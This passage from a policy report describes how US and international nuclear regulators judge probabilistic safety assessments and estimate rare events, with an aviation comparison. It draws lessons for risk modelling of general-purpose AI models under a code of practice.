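Nobody can prove that a PSA is complete, and parts of it, such as human reliability analysis, are still immature. Someone therefore has to decide when a model is good enough for a particular decision. In the United States, three groups share this job. A committee of engineers writes the requirements, and experienced analysts who did not build the model check whether it meets them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the requirements and the checking procedure, and then makes the decision.

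### International expectations

The advice in SSG-3 ranks below the IAEA's Safety Requirements, which set out what countries "shall" do. Neither binds national regulators, but the IAEA reports that the vast majority of its member states have adopted its standards for use in their own regulations.

The Safety Requirements call for both deterministic and probabilistic analysis, so a design must survive the fixed set of severe events even if its core damage frequency is low. They also call for independent verification of the safety assessment before the operator relies on it or sends it to the regulator. Because SSG-3 allows any method that meets its objectives, this verification matters more than the list of techniques.

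The agency also expects a "living PSA", which the operator updates as the plant, its procedures and its failure record change. US law requires this for newer reactors. A company with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must have a Level 1 and Level 2 PSA by the time it first loads fuel, and must upgrade it every four years. At first the model must cover only the kinds of accident for which an endorsed standard existed a year before fuel loading, but it must cover all kinds by the time the company applies to renew its licence.

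The guides also need updating. The IAEA revised SSG-3 in 2024, fourteen years after the first edition. According to *SSG-3 (Rev.1)*, a page from GRS, Germany's nuclear safety research organisation, most of the technical content was still valid, but the guide needed to include lessons from the Fukushima accident and newer work on multi-reactor sites and software reliability.

### Regulatory Guide 1.200

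Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), sets out what the NRC looks for in a probabilistic risk assessment. This version, Revision 3, was still the latest when the agency updated its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, in August 2025. The guide covers light-water reactors, the type that all US nuclear power stations use.

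An operator does not have to follow the guide if it can give the NRC a sufficient basis for a decision in some other way. It has a good reason to follow the guide, though, because NRC staff then concentrate on the key assumptions and on the weaknesses that other reviewers have found, instead of reviewing the model in depth.

The NRC judges a PSA on which accidents and operating conditions it covers, how detailed it is, whether the analysts carried out each technical step properly, and how closely it matches the real plant. The agency judges these again for each use, so no PSA is acceptable for every purpose. Analysts do not normally include pipe failures in a PSA, for example, but an operator that wants to change how it inspects its pipes has to add them.

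For the technical steps, the guide endorses a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society, with some exceptions and clarifications by NRC staff. The standard divides a PSA into elements such as initiating events, human reliability and data. Each element has a few high-level requirements, which state its objectives, and a longer list of supporting requirements, which are the minimum needed to meet the high-level ones. The standard mostly leaves the choice of method to analysts. The Code has no equivalent set of requirements between Measure 3.3 and the provider's choice of method.

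ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) reports that more than 200 professionals contribute to the committee that maintains it. The committee revised the standard substantially in 2022 and made small corrections in 2024, but Revision 3 of the NRC's guide still endorses the 2009 edition. NRC staff said in 2020 that they expected to endorse the next edition in a Revision 4. The US system relies on an older edition that the regulator has examined, whereas the Code expects providers to keep up with the forefront of research.

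### Capability categories

Some decisions need a better model than others, so the standard sets some requirements at more than one level, called capability categories. Category I is the minimum for a recognisable PSA. Category II requires more detail, plant-specific data and realism than Category I. It corresponds to current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most decisions.

For failure rates, for example, analysts at Category I can use generic figures for most equipment. At Category II, they have to calculate realistic estimates for the significant events from both generic and plant records, normally by Bayesian updating. For the plant whose diesel generators failed three times in 1,000 hours, a Category I model could use the industry average of 0.0012 failures per hour, while a Category II model would use the updated rate of 0.0016.

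The 2022 edition of the standard dropped Category III. ASME explains that Category II already calls for refined analysis of whatever matters most to the risk. Analysts can go further, but a standard that sets minimum requirements does not need to describe how.

The Code defines "state of the art" in a way that keeps a handful of companies from setting their own standard. The NRC's definition of current good practice guards against the same danger. It requires that the industry has widely accepted and adopted the practice, that publicly available analyses have shown it to be technically acceptable, and that the NRC has accepted it. The AI Office could apply the last two conditions to a method even if few providers used it.

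### Peer review

The operator arranges a peer review under an NRC-endorsed procedure written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Reviewers may not assess work that they or their immediate supervisors did or supervised. They should also have experience doing the kind of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewing it.

The team checks whether the analysts chose suitable methods and applied them correctly. It questions the assumptions, compares the results with PSAs of similar plants, and walks through the plant to see whether the model matches it. A clarification listed by Sandia National Laboratories requires the reviewers to look at enough of the model to agree on each applicable requirement, but they do not have to check every pump. The model can meet a requirement despite a few isolated mistakes, but not if there is a systematic omission.

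The report lists problems as "findings". The operator can close a finding by correcting the model and having an independent team confirm the correction. Since 2017 the NRC has not required operators to include closed findings in later applications, which gives operators an incentive to close as many as possible.

An operator may also leave a finding open if it justifies why the problem does not affect the decision, for example with a sensitivity study showing that the significant accident sequences stay the same. For each type of hazard, such as fires, the NRC recommends treating as significant the highest-ranked sequences that together account for 95% of core damage frequency, plus any sequence that contributes more than 1% individually. A single event is significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.005 or if the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen.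 Every event in the diesel generator example would meet this definition.

The reviewers probably come mostly from the nuclear industry, because few other people have built a PSA. They might be lenient as a result, although the NRC can audit the results of their review. An AI provider would find it harder to recruit reviewers, because hardly anyone outside the largest AI companies has built a detailed risk model of a general-purpose AI model, and the people inside those companies work for competitors.

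### Methods with no track record

Until 2020 the system had trouble with methods that the standard did not cover. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing*, by NRC staff members Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody (2020), explains that the 2009 edition of the standard neither defined new methods nor set requirements for them. Reviewers had nothing to check such a method against, and confidence in peer review suffered. As a stopgap, when the NRC allowed operators to use their PSA to calculate how long equipment could stay out of service, it required them to get its approval before using any method it had not already accepted. The AI Office is in a similar position with Measure 3.3.

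The owners of pressurised water reactors drafted the missing criteria in workshops that included the NRC and the standards committee, and three trial reviews shaped the final wording, as Linthicum (2020) describes in *Newly Developed Method Requirements*. The NRC endorsed them in Revision 3. They consist of 21 supporting requirements under six high-level ones, which are in substance:

1. The developer states what the method is for and what it covers.
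2. The method rests on sound science and engineering that are relevant to this purpose.
3. The data are relevant and sound, and the developer has analysed them properly. They need not be numerical.
4. The developer identifies the assumptions and describes the uncertainties.
5. The results are reproducible, reasonable and consistent with the data and assumptions.
6. The documentation allows others to trace the work and use the method in their own models.

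None of these requires a history of use or of correct predictions.

An operator first has to decide whether a method counts as new. The NRC's definition covers methods developed separately from current practice and fundamental changes to it. Such methods can be mundane. One entry in *Level 1 General PRA Methods*, a public register kept by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, is a more detailed way to turn raw test data on emergency diesel generators into failure rates.

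Specialists then review the method independently of any particular plant. They examine the supporting material in detail, whereas reviewers of an ordinary PSA check samples. The operator must close every finding before using the method and cannot argue, as it could with an established method, that a finding makes no difference. The reviewers' conclusions go to the NRC in a summary report. When a plant adopts the method, a further review checks that its analysts have built it into the PSA correctly. If the developer cannot close a finding, the operator can still submit the method to the NRC for a decision.

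A method's acceptance in other fields can also count in its favour. A working paper published by the NRC grades methods by how thoroughly others have vetted them, and its scale includes acceptance by a non-nuclear regulator or industry. Under that approach, fault trees would already have some credibility when an AI provider first used them.

This procedure is probably the most useful part of the US system for general-purpose AI, because it relies on reasons that outsiders can check rather than on a track record. However, reviewers can establish that a method is clear, well founded and repeatable without knowing whether its numbers are right. In a reactor PSA, a new method usually replaces one part of a mature model, which limits the damage if the method is wrong. An AI risk model would lack this protection because almost every part of it would be new.

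The NRC may soon give operators more freedom over another group of methods, the calculations behind a plant's safety analysis. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would let operators make changes to these methods without the NRC review those changes now need, provided they run an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Under the rule, the NRC would judge how an operator tests its methods rather than review each change. The operator's programme would include validation, which means comparing a model's results with measurements. An AI provider could do this for only some parts of its risk model.

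### What the results are compared with

Once a regulator trusts a model, it still has to decide what result is acceptable. SSG-3 cites objectives from the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group: a core damage frequency of no more than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for future ones. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the objective for existing plants would average one core damage accident per century.

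The plant with two diesel generators had a core damage frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the objective for existing plants but not the one for future plants. But that figure covers only the loss of off-site power. A fair comparison would also include broken pipes, fires, floods, earthquakes and everything else that could damage the core. Leaving out a hazard makes a plant look safer, so regulators have to check what a model covers before comparing its result with an objective.

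The NRC set out its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement and based them on the risks people already face. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. If the ordinary risk of accidental death is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add about 5 in 10 million a year.

An operator would need a Level 3 PSA to compare a plant with these goals directly, and most do not have one. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a substitute for the risk of later deaths from cancer, and large early release frequency as a substitute for the risk of early deaths. Large early release frequency measures how often accidents are expected to release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect the public.

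These substitutes work because engineers understand fairly well how a damaged core could lead to deaths. General-purpose AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage, meaning an event short of the final harm that reliably signals danger and whose frequency a risk model can estimate. The Code's capability tiers partly serve this purpose, but a capability is a property of an AI model rather than an event with a frequency.

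Regulatory Guide 1.174 deals with operators that want to change something at a licensed plant. It sets limits on how far the change may raise the core damage frequency:

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC normally treats the proposal |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it, even without a calculated total, unless the total may be well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it if the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
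| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

Suppose the operator in the example wants to spend more time maintaining its generators, which would raise each one's probability of failing independently from 0.0475 to 0.0575. If nothing else changes, the core damage frequency would rise by 0.03 × (0.0575² − 0.0475²) × 0.1, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. This increase falls in the middle band, so the operator also has to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ a year.

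An increase in risk can be easier to estimate than the total risk, because some errors cancel out when analysts compare two runs of the same model. In this example, the term for shared causes is the same before and after the change, so it doesn't affect the difference. The Code similarly requires providers to report risks with and without safeguards. The difference between those two estimates may be more reliable than either one alone, unless the main uncertainty is about the safeguards themselves.

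### Why the number never decides alone

An operator that stays within these limits must also meet four conditions in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Its proposal must comply with existing regulations, unless it requests an exemption or a rule change. The proposal must preserve defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. It must keep sufficient safety margins, and the operator must monitor the effects afterwards.

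The NRC calls such decisions "risk-informed", meaning that the calculated risk is one consideration among several. In a "risk-based" system, it alone would determine the decision. The agency's 1995 policy statement encouraged wider use of PSA, but only as far as the methods and data could support it and "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach".

The NRC is cautious because many PSAs do not cover every hazard or operating condition, and because experts have no agreed method for some questions. It accepts that competent analysts can make different assumptions and still comply with the standard. Operators must therefore run sensitivity studies on the assumptions that could influence the decision. Where a PSA omits a hazard or operating condition, the operator may also limit its proposal to the parts of the plant that the model covers, or use a deliberately pessimistic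 calculation to show that the missing risk is small.

Defence in depth may also help in accidents that nobody modelled. If regulators will not rely on a risk estimate alone for reactors, which have decades of failure data, an AI provider has even less reason to rely on one alone.

### Reactors without an operating history

Some new reactor designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt as a coolant, and the industry has little operating experience with them. For these designs, the counterpart to Regulatory Guide 1.200 is Regulatory Guide 1.247, which endorses a separate PSA standard and peer review procedure. The NRC has issued it only for trial use, so its positions are not final and staff may revise them as they gain experience. The trial was meant to last two years from May 2022, but the NRC extended it in 2024 and then issued a revised trial version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk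 Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). The AI Office could likewise publish provisional criteria for Measure 3.3 now, since gaining enough experience to write final ones could take years.

The NRC has also written a new licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 53, with such designs in mind. Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) that the NRC announced the final text in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is optional, so developers can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as more prescriptive.

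New reactor designs may also need new measures of risk. Core damage frequency means little for a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide for developing other measures and their targets, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

For an early version of Part 53, NRC staff drafted an alternative to a full PSA, the *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Methodology*, but warned that the draft was not an official position. The developer would analyse an accident at least as bad as any the plant could plausibly have, and show that the risk would be acceptable even on very pessimistic assumptions about how often it happened. The developer would still look for serious weaknesses in the design but would not need to estimate a frequency for every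 accident sequence.

This approach needs much less failure data, but it works only if the worst plausible accident is mild, as it might be for a very small reactor. An AI provider could use it for a model too weak to help with a serious attack. For the most capable models, the worst plausible outcome could be a biological attack with mass casualties, so the provider would have to show that such an attack is very unlikely.

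## Estimating reactor events that have rarely or never happened

Even the nuclear industry has no failure data on some of the events that matter most. For example, no power reactor has ever had its largest cooling pipe break in two, but analysts building a PSA still have to estimate how often that would happen.

The first full PSA, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), covered two US plants. Reactors had run for fewer than 200 years in total by then, according to the NRC, so the analysts based their pipe-break figures mainly on failures of oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for the length of pipe. By the 2000s the nuclear record was much longer but still contained no large breaks, so the NRC turned to experts for estimates.

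### Asking experts about broken pipes

The NRC was considering a rule that would base emergency cooling requirements on a break smaller than a break of the largest pipe, so it needed to know how quickly the frequency of breaks falls as their size increases. It could not determine this from statistics, and calculations of crack growth were too uncertain to rely on alone. In 2003 the agency therefore began a structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) reports the results.

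The organisers listed 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12. Each had at least 25 years of experience in a relevant field, such as materials, pipe design or stress analysis. They came from reactor manufacturers, a power company, consultancies, national laboratories and two European safety organisations.

Nobody can check an expert's estimate about a pipe that has never broken, so the organisers first asked the panel questions with known answers, such as how many American men were 65 or over and how common certain illnesses were among them. Participants answered each question with a range that should have had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell within 82% of the ranges for the number of men, 61% for rates of illness, and a little over 70% for ratios between two age groups. The participants were overconfident, as people usually are, though somewhat less so about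 ratios than about rates of illness.

For the real questions, the organisers therefore asked mostly for ratios. A few panel members estimated how often particular pipes would break under specified conditions, for some "base cases". Every expert then judged how much more or less often other pipes would break, giving a middle value and a range with a 5% chance that the true value was above it and a 5% chance that it was below. They also had to explain their reasoning. The organisers interviewed each expert separately for a day so that nobody would defer to the group. At a later meeting, the experts saw the preliminary results and could change their answers.

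The organisers then corrected for overconfidence by widening any expert's range that was narrower than the panel's typical range to match it. This raised the mean estimates by a factor of two at most. They combined the experts' estimates using the geometric mean, which in effect averages the exponents. Suppose nine experts put a frequency at 10⁻⁶ a year and a tenth puts it at 10⁻⁴. The ordinary average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, most of which comes from the tenth expert, while the geometric mean is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

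The table gives some of the results for the two common types of reactor, per year of a plant's life. The last column shows how much higher the mean would be with the ordinary average, before the correction for overconfidence.

| Reactor type and width of break | Low end (5%) | Mean | High end (95%) | Ordinary average is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water, over 1.3 cm | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 1.5 times |
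| Pressurised water, over 18 cm | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 times |
| Pressurised water, over 79 cm | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 26 times |
| Boiling water, over 1.3 cm | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 times |
| Boiling water, over 18 cm | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 41 times |
| Boiling water, over 104 cm | 6.3 × 10⁻¹² | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 times |

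In pressurised water reactors, the top of the range is about 33 times the bottom for the smallest breaks and over 2,000 times the bottom for the largest. The range is wider for the largest breaks because the experts had to extrapolate further from events that had happened.

A single expert caused most of the 41-fold difference. This expert thought corrosion cracks in the large recirculation pipes of boiling water reactors would lead directly to a large break about a hundred times as often as the others did. That estimate dominates the ordinary average but has little effect on the geometric mean. No formula can determine whether the expert was wrong or had noticed something the others missed.

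The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose and left the choice to users. This is honest, but it also lets an operator choose the method that gives the more convenient number. For the proposed rule, NRC staff considered the results of every method.

Only the smallest breaks have happened often enough to compare the panel's estimates with the operating record. In boiling water reactors they occurred 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, close to the panel's estimate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. In pressurised water reactors they occurred 3.6 × 10⁻³ times a year. The panel's estimate was twice that, mainly because the experts expected more trouble from a type of cracking that had become a concern. Many of the experts had started from the operating record, which weakens the comparison as support for their estimates. The estimates also depend on plants following the regulations and regulators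 keeping up their oversight, and they leave out earthquakes.

### Earthquakes and the range of defensible views

Earthquakes pose a different problem because seismologists disagree about which models to use as well as the numbers to put in them. In the 1980s, two large studies of the central and eastern United States both relied on expert judgement but reached significantly different results. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997. The current version is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

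A SSHAC study is meant to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest defensible value. The experts usually express this as a logic tree, whose branches are rival models with weights. Suppose one model predicts that shaking at a site will exceed a certain strength once in 10,000 years, and another predicts four times. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 2.2 times in 10,000 years, but the report also keeps both values so that readers can see the disagreement.

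The procedure separates people who advocate a model from those who judge it. *Proponents* argue for a particular model and answer criticism of it. *Resource experts* present data without recommending how to use them. *Evaluators* hear both, build the logic tree and take responsibility for it. They may briefly argue for their own models but must announce the change of role and then return to impartiality. A panel of independent reviewers follows the work from the start and can object before the evaluators have finished the model.

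The four study levels differ mostly in how many people take part and how much they interact:

- At Level 1, about two evaluators review the literature, and about two reviewers check their work.
- At Level 2, the evaluators also consult outside experts and see preliminary results before they finalise the model.
- At Level 3, larger teams hold at least three workshops, on the data, the rival models and the preliminary results.
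- At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate logic tree, and a facilitator combines them and justifies the weights.

The largest jump in cost is between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as equally trustworthy and recommends using either for a new study of a critical nuclear site. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it asked the operators of every active US plant to reassess their earthquake hazard, and they did so at Level 3. Smaller questions need only a lower-level study. In 2021, for example, NRC staff and others documented a Level 2 study of how the ground under a site affects the shaking.

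SSHAC evaluators are supposed to learn from one another and change their minds, whereas the organisers of the elicitation on pipes interviewed experts separately to obtain their existing opinions. To keep evaluators from settling on a familiar number, the guidelines suggest showing early results only relative to a reference case. Evaluators can then see which assumptions matter, but not whether the hazard looks high or low for the plant.

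The guidelines also forbid evaluators from giving a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to appear inclusive. They must leave it out and explain why. This prevents bad models from accumulating in the logic tree, but it also means that a wrongly rejected model has no effect on the result.

The NRC admits that "there is no quantitative test" of whether a study has captured the right range of views. The rules require clearly defined roles, an objective evaluation of all relevant data and models, a model that represents the uncertainty, documentation detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce the calculation, and a closing letter from the reviewers. They do not require data on past success. The regulator may observe the workshops and can still reject the study afterwards. It also asks, for example, whether the evaluators heard from a suitable range of proponents and whether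 any of the reviewers' objections remain open.

The AI Office could ask very similar questions about a method under Measure 3.3. But SSHAC relies on outside seismologists who publish competing models, and AI has too few outside experts for this, just as it does for peer review.

### When several teams model the same system

A peer review can show that one team followed the rules, but not that a second team would have got the same answer. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested whether teams would agree by giving several of them the same problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four such exercises, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and complete accident sequences.

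In the second exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, according to Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988). Their estimates of the same errors differed by orders of magnitude. The estimates varied widely between teams that used the same method, and also between methods when a single team tried several.

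The Ispra teams could compare their results only with one another. In a later international study, teams of analysts predicted how real nuclear plant crews would perform in simulated accidents at the Halden research simulator in Norway. Independent experts then compared the predictions with what the crews did, as the NRC describes. The predicted probabilities again varied widely.

That study had only one team for most methods, so it could not separate the effect of the method from that of the analysts. A follow-up with crews from a US plant assigned several teams of analysts to each method. Teams using the same method still disagreed, largely because they had understood the operators' task differently before they calculated anything.

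Even a simulator is a limited test of small probabilities. The international study had fourteen crews. If all fourteen succeed at a task, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), whereas a PSA may use a figure of 1% or 0.1%. The simulator can therefore reveal bad predictions about difficult tasks, but it cannot confirm that the low failure probability predicted for an easy task is correct.

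### Estimated and observed core damage

WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Later PSAs of operating plants have mostly given between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Severe core damage has occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate depends on how one counts:

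| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors, worldwide | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents, worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Including the partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors would roughly double the number of damaged reactors and raise the rate further. Counting reactors rather than accidents shows how many cores have melted, but for a statistical test it is better to count Fukushima once, because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

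With so few accidents, the observed rate could differ a lot from the true rate by chance. If the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. At 10⁻⁴, the objective for existing plants, the chance is about 32%, and at 10⁻⁵ it is about 0.1%. The record is therefore somewhat worse than expected under the higher estimates but compatible with them. It is very hard to reconcile with a worldwide average of one accident in 100,000 reactor-years.

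Defenders of PSA reply that a worldwide average is the wrong comparison. A PSA describes one plant as it is today, and nobody had done one for Three Mile Island before the accident there. Western regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. Operators of other plants changed their equipment and training after each accident, so the historical accident rate should overstate the current one. They argue that the Fukushima analysts left out a hazard but that their methods were sound.

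Much of this is right, and the historical rate is a poor estimate for any particular modern plant. But each exclusion comes after the accident, when it is easy to see what was special about it, and removing accidents one by one will always bring the record into line with the models. The improvements are real but hard to measure. US reactors have run for some 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another such accident, but even if the true rate were 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, they would have had about a 40% chance of avoiding one.

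The NRC gets more information from the record by studying near misses. For each serious incident, analysts put the failures that occurred into a PSA and calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Near misses are far more common than accidents, and analysts can use them to detect a trend. They are only a partial check on PSA, however, because analysts use a PSA to estimate how close each incident came to core damage.

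### The Fukushima tsunami

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid. The operating reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Only one of the site's thirteen emergency generators could still supply power. This air-cooled generator, in a separate building, saved reactors 5 and 6. A few other air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but the water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the plant.

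The Fukushima Daiichi plant's original design assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake. Its owner, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to about 6. Also in 2002, a Japanese government body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast, including off Fukushima. TEPCO applied this forecast to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. It considered the forecast unproven, asked a committee of engineers to study the question, and had built no new defences by 2011.

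The plant's deterministic analysis included a tsunami that was much too small, and its PSA did not cover tsunamis at all. A good PSA result for internal failures therefore did not measure the tsunami risk. The IAEA calls this kind of omission incompleteness uncertainty.

A SSHAC-style study might have helped, because the evaluators would have had to hear from the forecast's proponents and either give the forecast some weight or explain to the reviewers in writing why they had rejected it. Even a modest weight would probably have made the 15-metre wave hard to ignore, given what it would do to the generators, though no procedure could have made TEPCO act on the result.

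Data on rare natural hazards will remain scarce. Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches*, point out that records of natural hazards are inadequate beyond the last 200 years. Regulators are interested in events that happen once in 10,000 years, so adequate records cover about 2% of that period. Analysts should also consider combinations of hazards, such as a hurricane that washes away a barrier island before a second hurricane arrives. Brinkman and colleagues count more than 120 single hazards, which make over 7,000 possible pairs, and analysts have to discard most of these pairs without detailed study.

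Many operators responded to Fukushima by storing portable pumps and generators away from the reactors. This protects against floods nobody has predicted as well as those in the model. However, Brinkman and colleagues observe that there is little information on how reliable the equipment is, or on how well crews could connect it on a damaged site.

### Rankings and absolute numbers

Critics attacked WASH-1400 soon after it appeared, partly because its summary compared the risk from reactors with that from meteorites. The NRC commissioned a review, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and published in 1978. The reviewers could not tell whether the calculated accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also considered event trees and fault trees an advance and wanted the NRC to use them more, especially to decide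 which safety problems deserved attention. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The normal supply of feedwater failed, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a very large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, equipment failures during operation and human error contributed more to the risk. That ranking was useful even though nobody could vouch for the report's estimate of the total risk.

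In the elicitation on pipes, too, the experts largely agreed that welds were the most likely places for a failure, and that a small pipe was more likely to break completely than a large pipe was to open a hole of the same size. They disagreed much more about how often these failures would happen.

Rankings are more robust than totals, as are estimated changes in risk, because many errors affect all the results alike. In the example with two diesel generators, doubling the frequency of lost off-site power doubles the core damage frequency but leaves each failure's share of it unchanged. An error about one failure can still change the ranking. If the model uses a beta factor of 0.01 when the true value is 0.05, shared causes appear to account for 17% of the core damage frequency instead of 53%, and the operator might improve the existing generators when it should have bought one of a different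 design. The ranking also omits any hazard missing from the model, like the tsunami at Fukushima.

An AI provider would therefore find it easier to defend a comparison of how much two safeguards reduce risk than a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million a year. If it does give a numerical probability under Measure 3.4, nuclear experience suggests that it should also publish the range of its experts' estimates and how it combined them, because the choice of average alone can change the result forty-fold.

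## Aircraft safety assessment under ARP4761A

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for individual "failure conditions", which are failures described by their effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever the cause. Loss of all wheel braking during landing is one example. The strictest limit, for catastrophic failure conditions, is about one in a billion per flight hour. This is close to the IAEA's objective for core damage at future reactors (10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour), but the nuclear objective covers all accidents at a reactor together, while the aviation limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately.

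### The rule, the guidance and the industry's practice

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations requires that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. Hazardous failure conditions must be "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". The European Union's rule, CS 25.1309, closely matches this.

Official guidance explains what these words mean and how a manufacturer can show that it complies. The American guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular also known as AC 25.1309-1B, which replaced a 1988 edition. The circular is not legally binding, and the FAA will consider other ways of showing compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version, AMC 25.1309, with the same severity classes and probability terms.

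The detailed methods come from industry. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), known as ARP4761A, is 692 pages long. EUROCAE publishes a counterpart, ED-135. SAE's companion document, ARP4754B, covers the development of aircraft and their systems.

SAE International says that "other processes may be equally effective", but a manufacturer that prefers one has to persuade the authority that certifies the aircraft, and usually others too if it wants to sell the aircraft abroad. The FAA advises manufacturers to get its agreement early. Following the industry's methods doesn't guarantee approval, because the FAA recognises them only "when correctly applied" and can ask for more evidence. Still, manufacturers and authorities have a detailed process to compare an alternative with, whereas Measure 3.3 of the Code does not give AI providers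 one.

The FAA also tells manufacturers to use the latest version of the industry documents, whereas the NRC endorses a particular edition of the nuclear standard. The FAA's approach keeps up with the industry but leaves more decisions to the committees that write the documents.

Like nuclear PSA, aircraft safety assessment leaves out malicious acts. ARP4761A does not cover security threats, which separate industry documents address, and the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events a manufacturer must consider.

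### Functional hazard assessment

In 2011 SAE published a worked example, AIR6110, about the wheel brakes of a fictional airliner, the S18. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes the example and analyses it further. The S18 carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours and has brakes on the eight wheels of its main landing gear.

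The process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the ground, and ask how each function could go wrong. The brakes might not work, work on one side only, or come on when they should not. For each case, the analysts consider the phase of flight, whether the crew would notice, and the effects on the aircraft and the people aboard. They do this first for the whole aircraft and then for each system.

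The analysts then give each failure condition a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be and how thoroughly the manufacturer has to analyse it. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Analysis usually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | Check that the failure cannot affect other functions |
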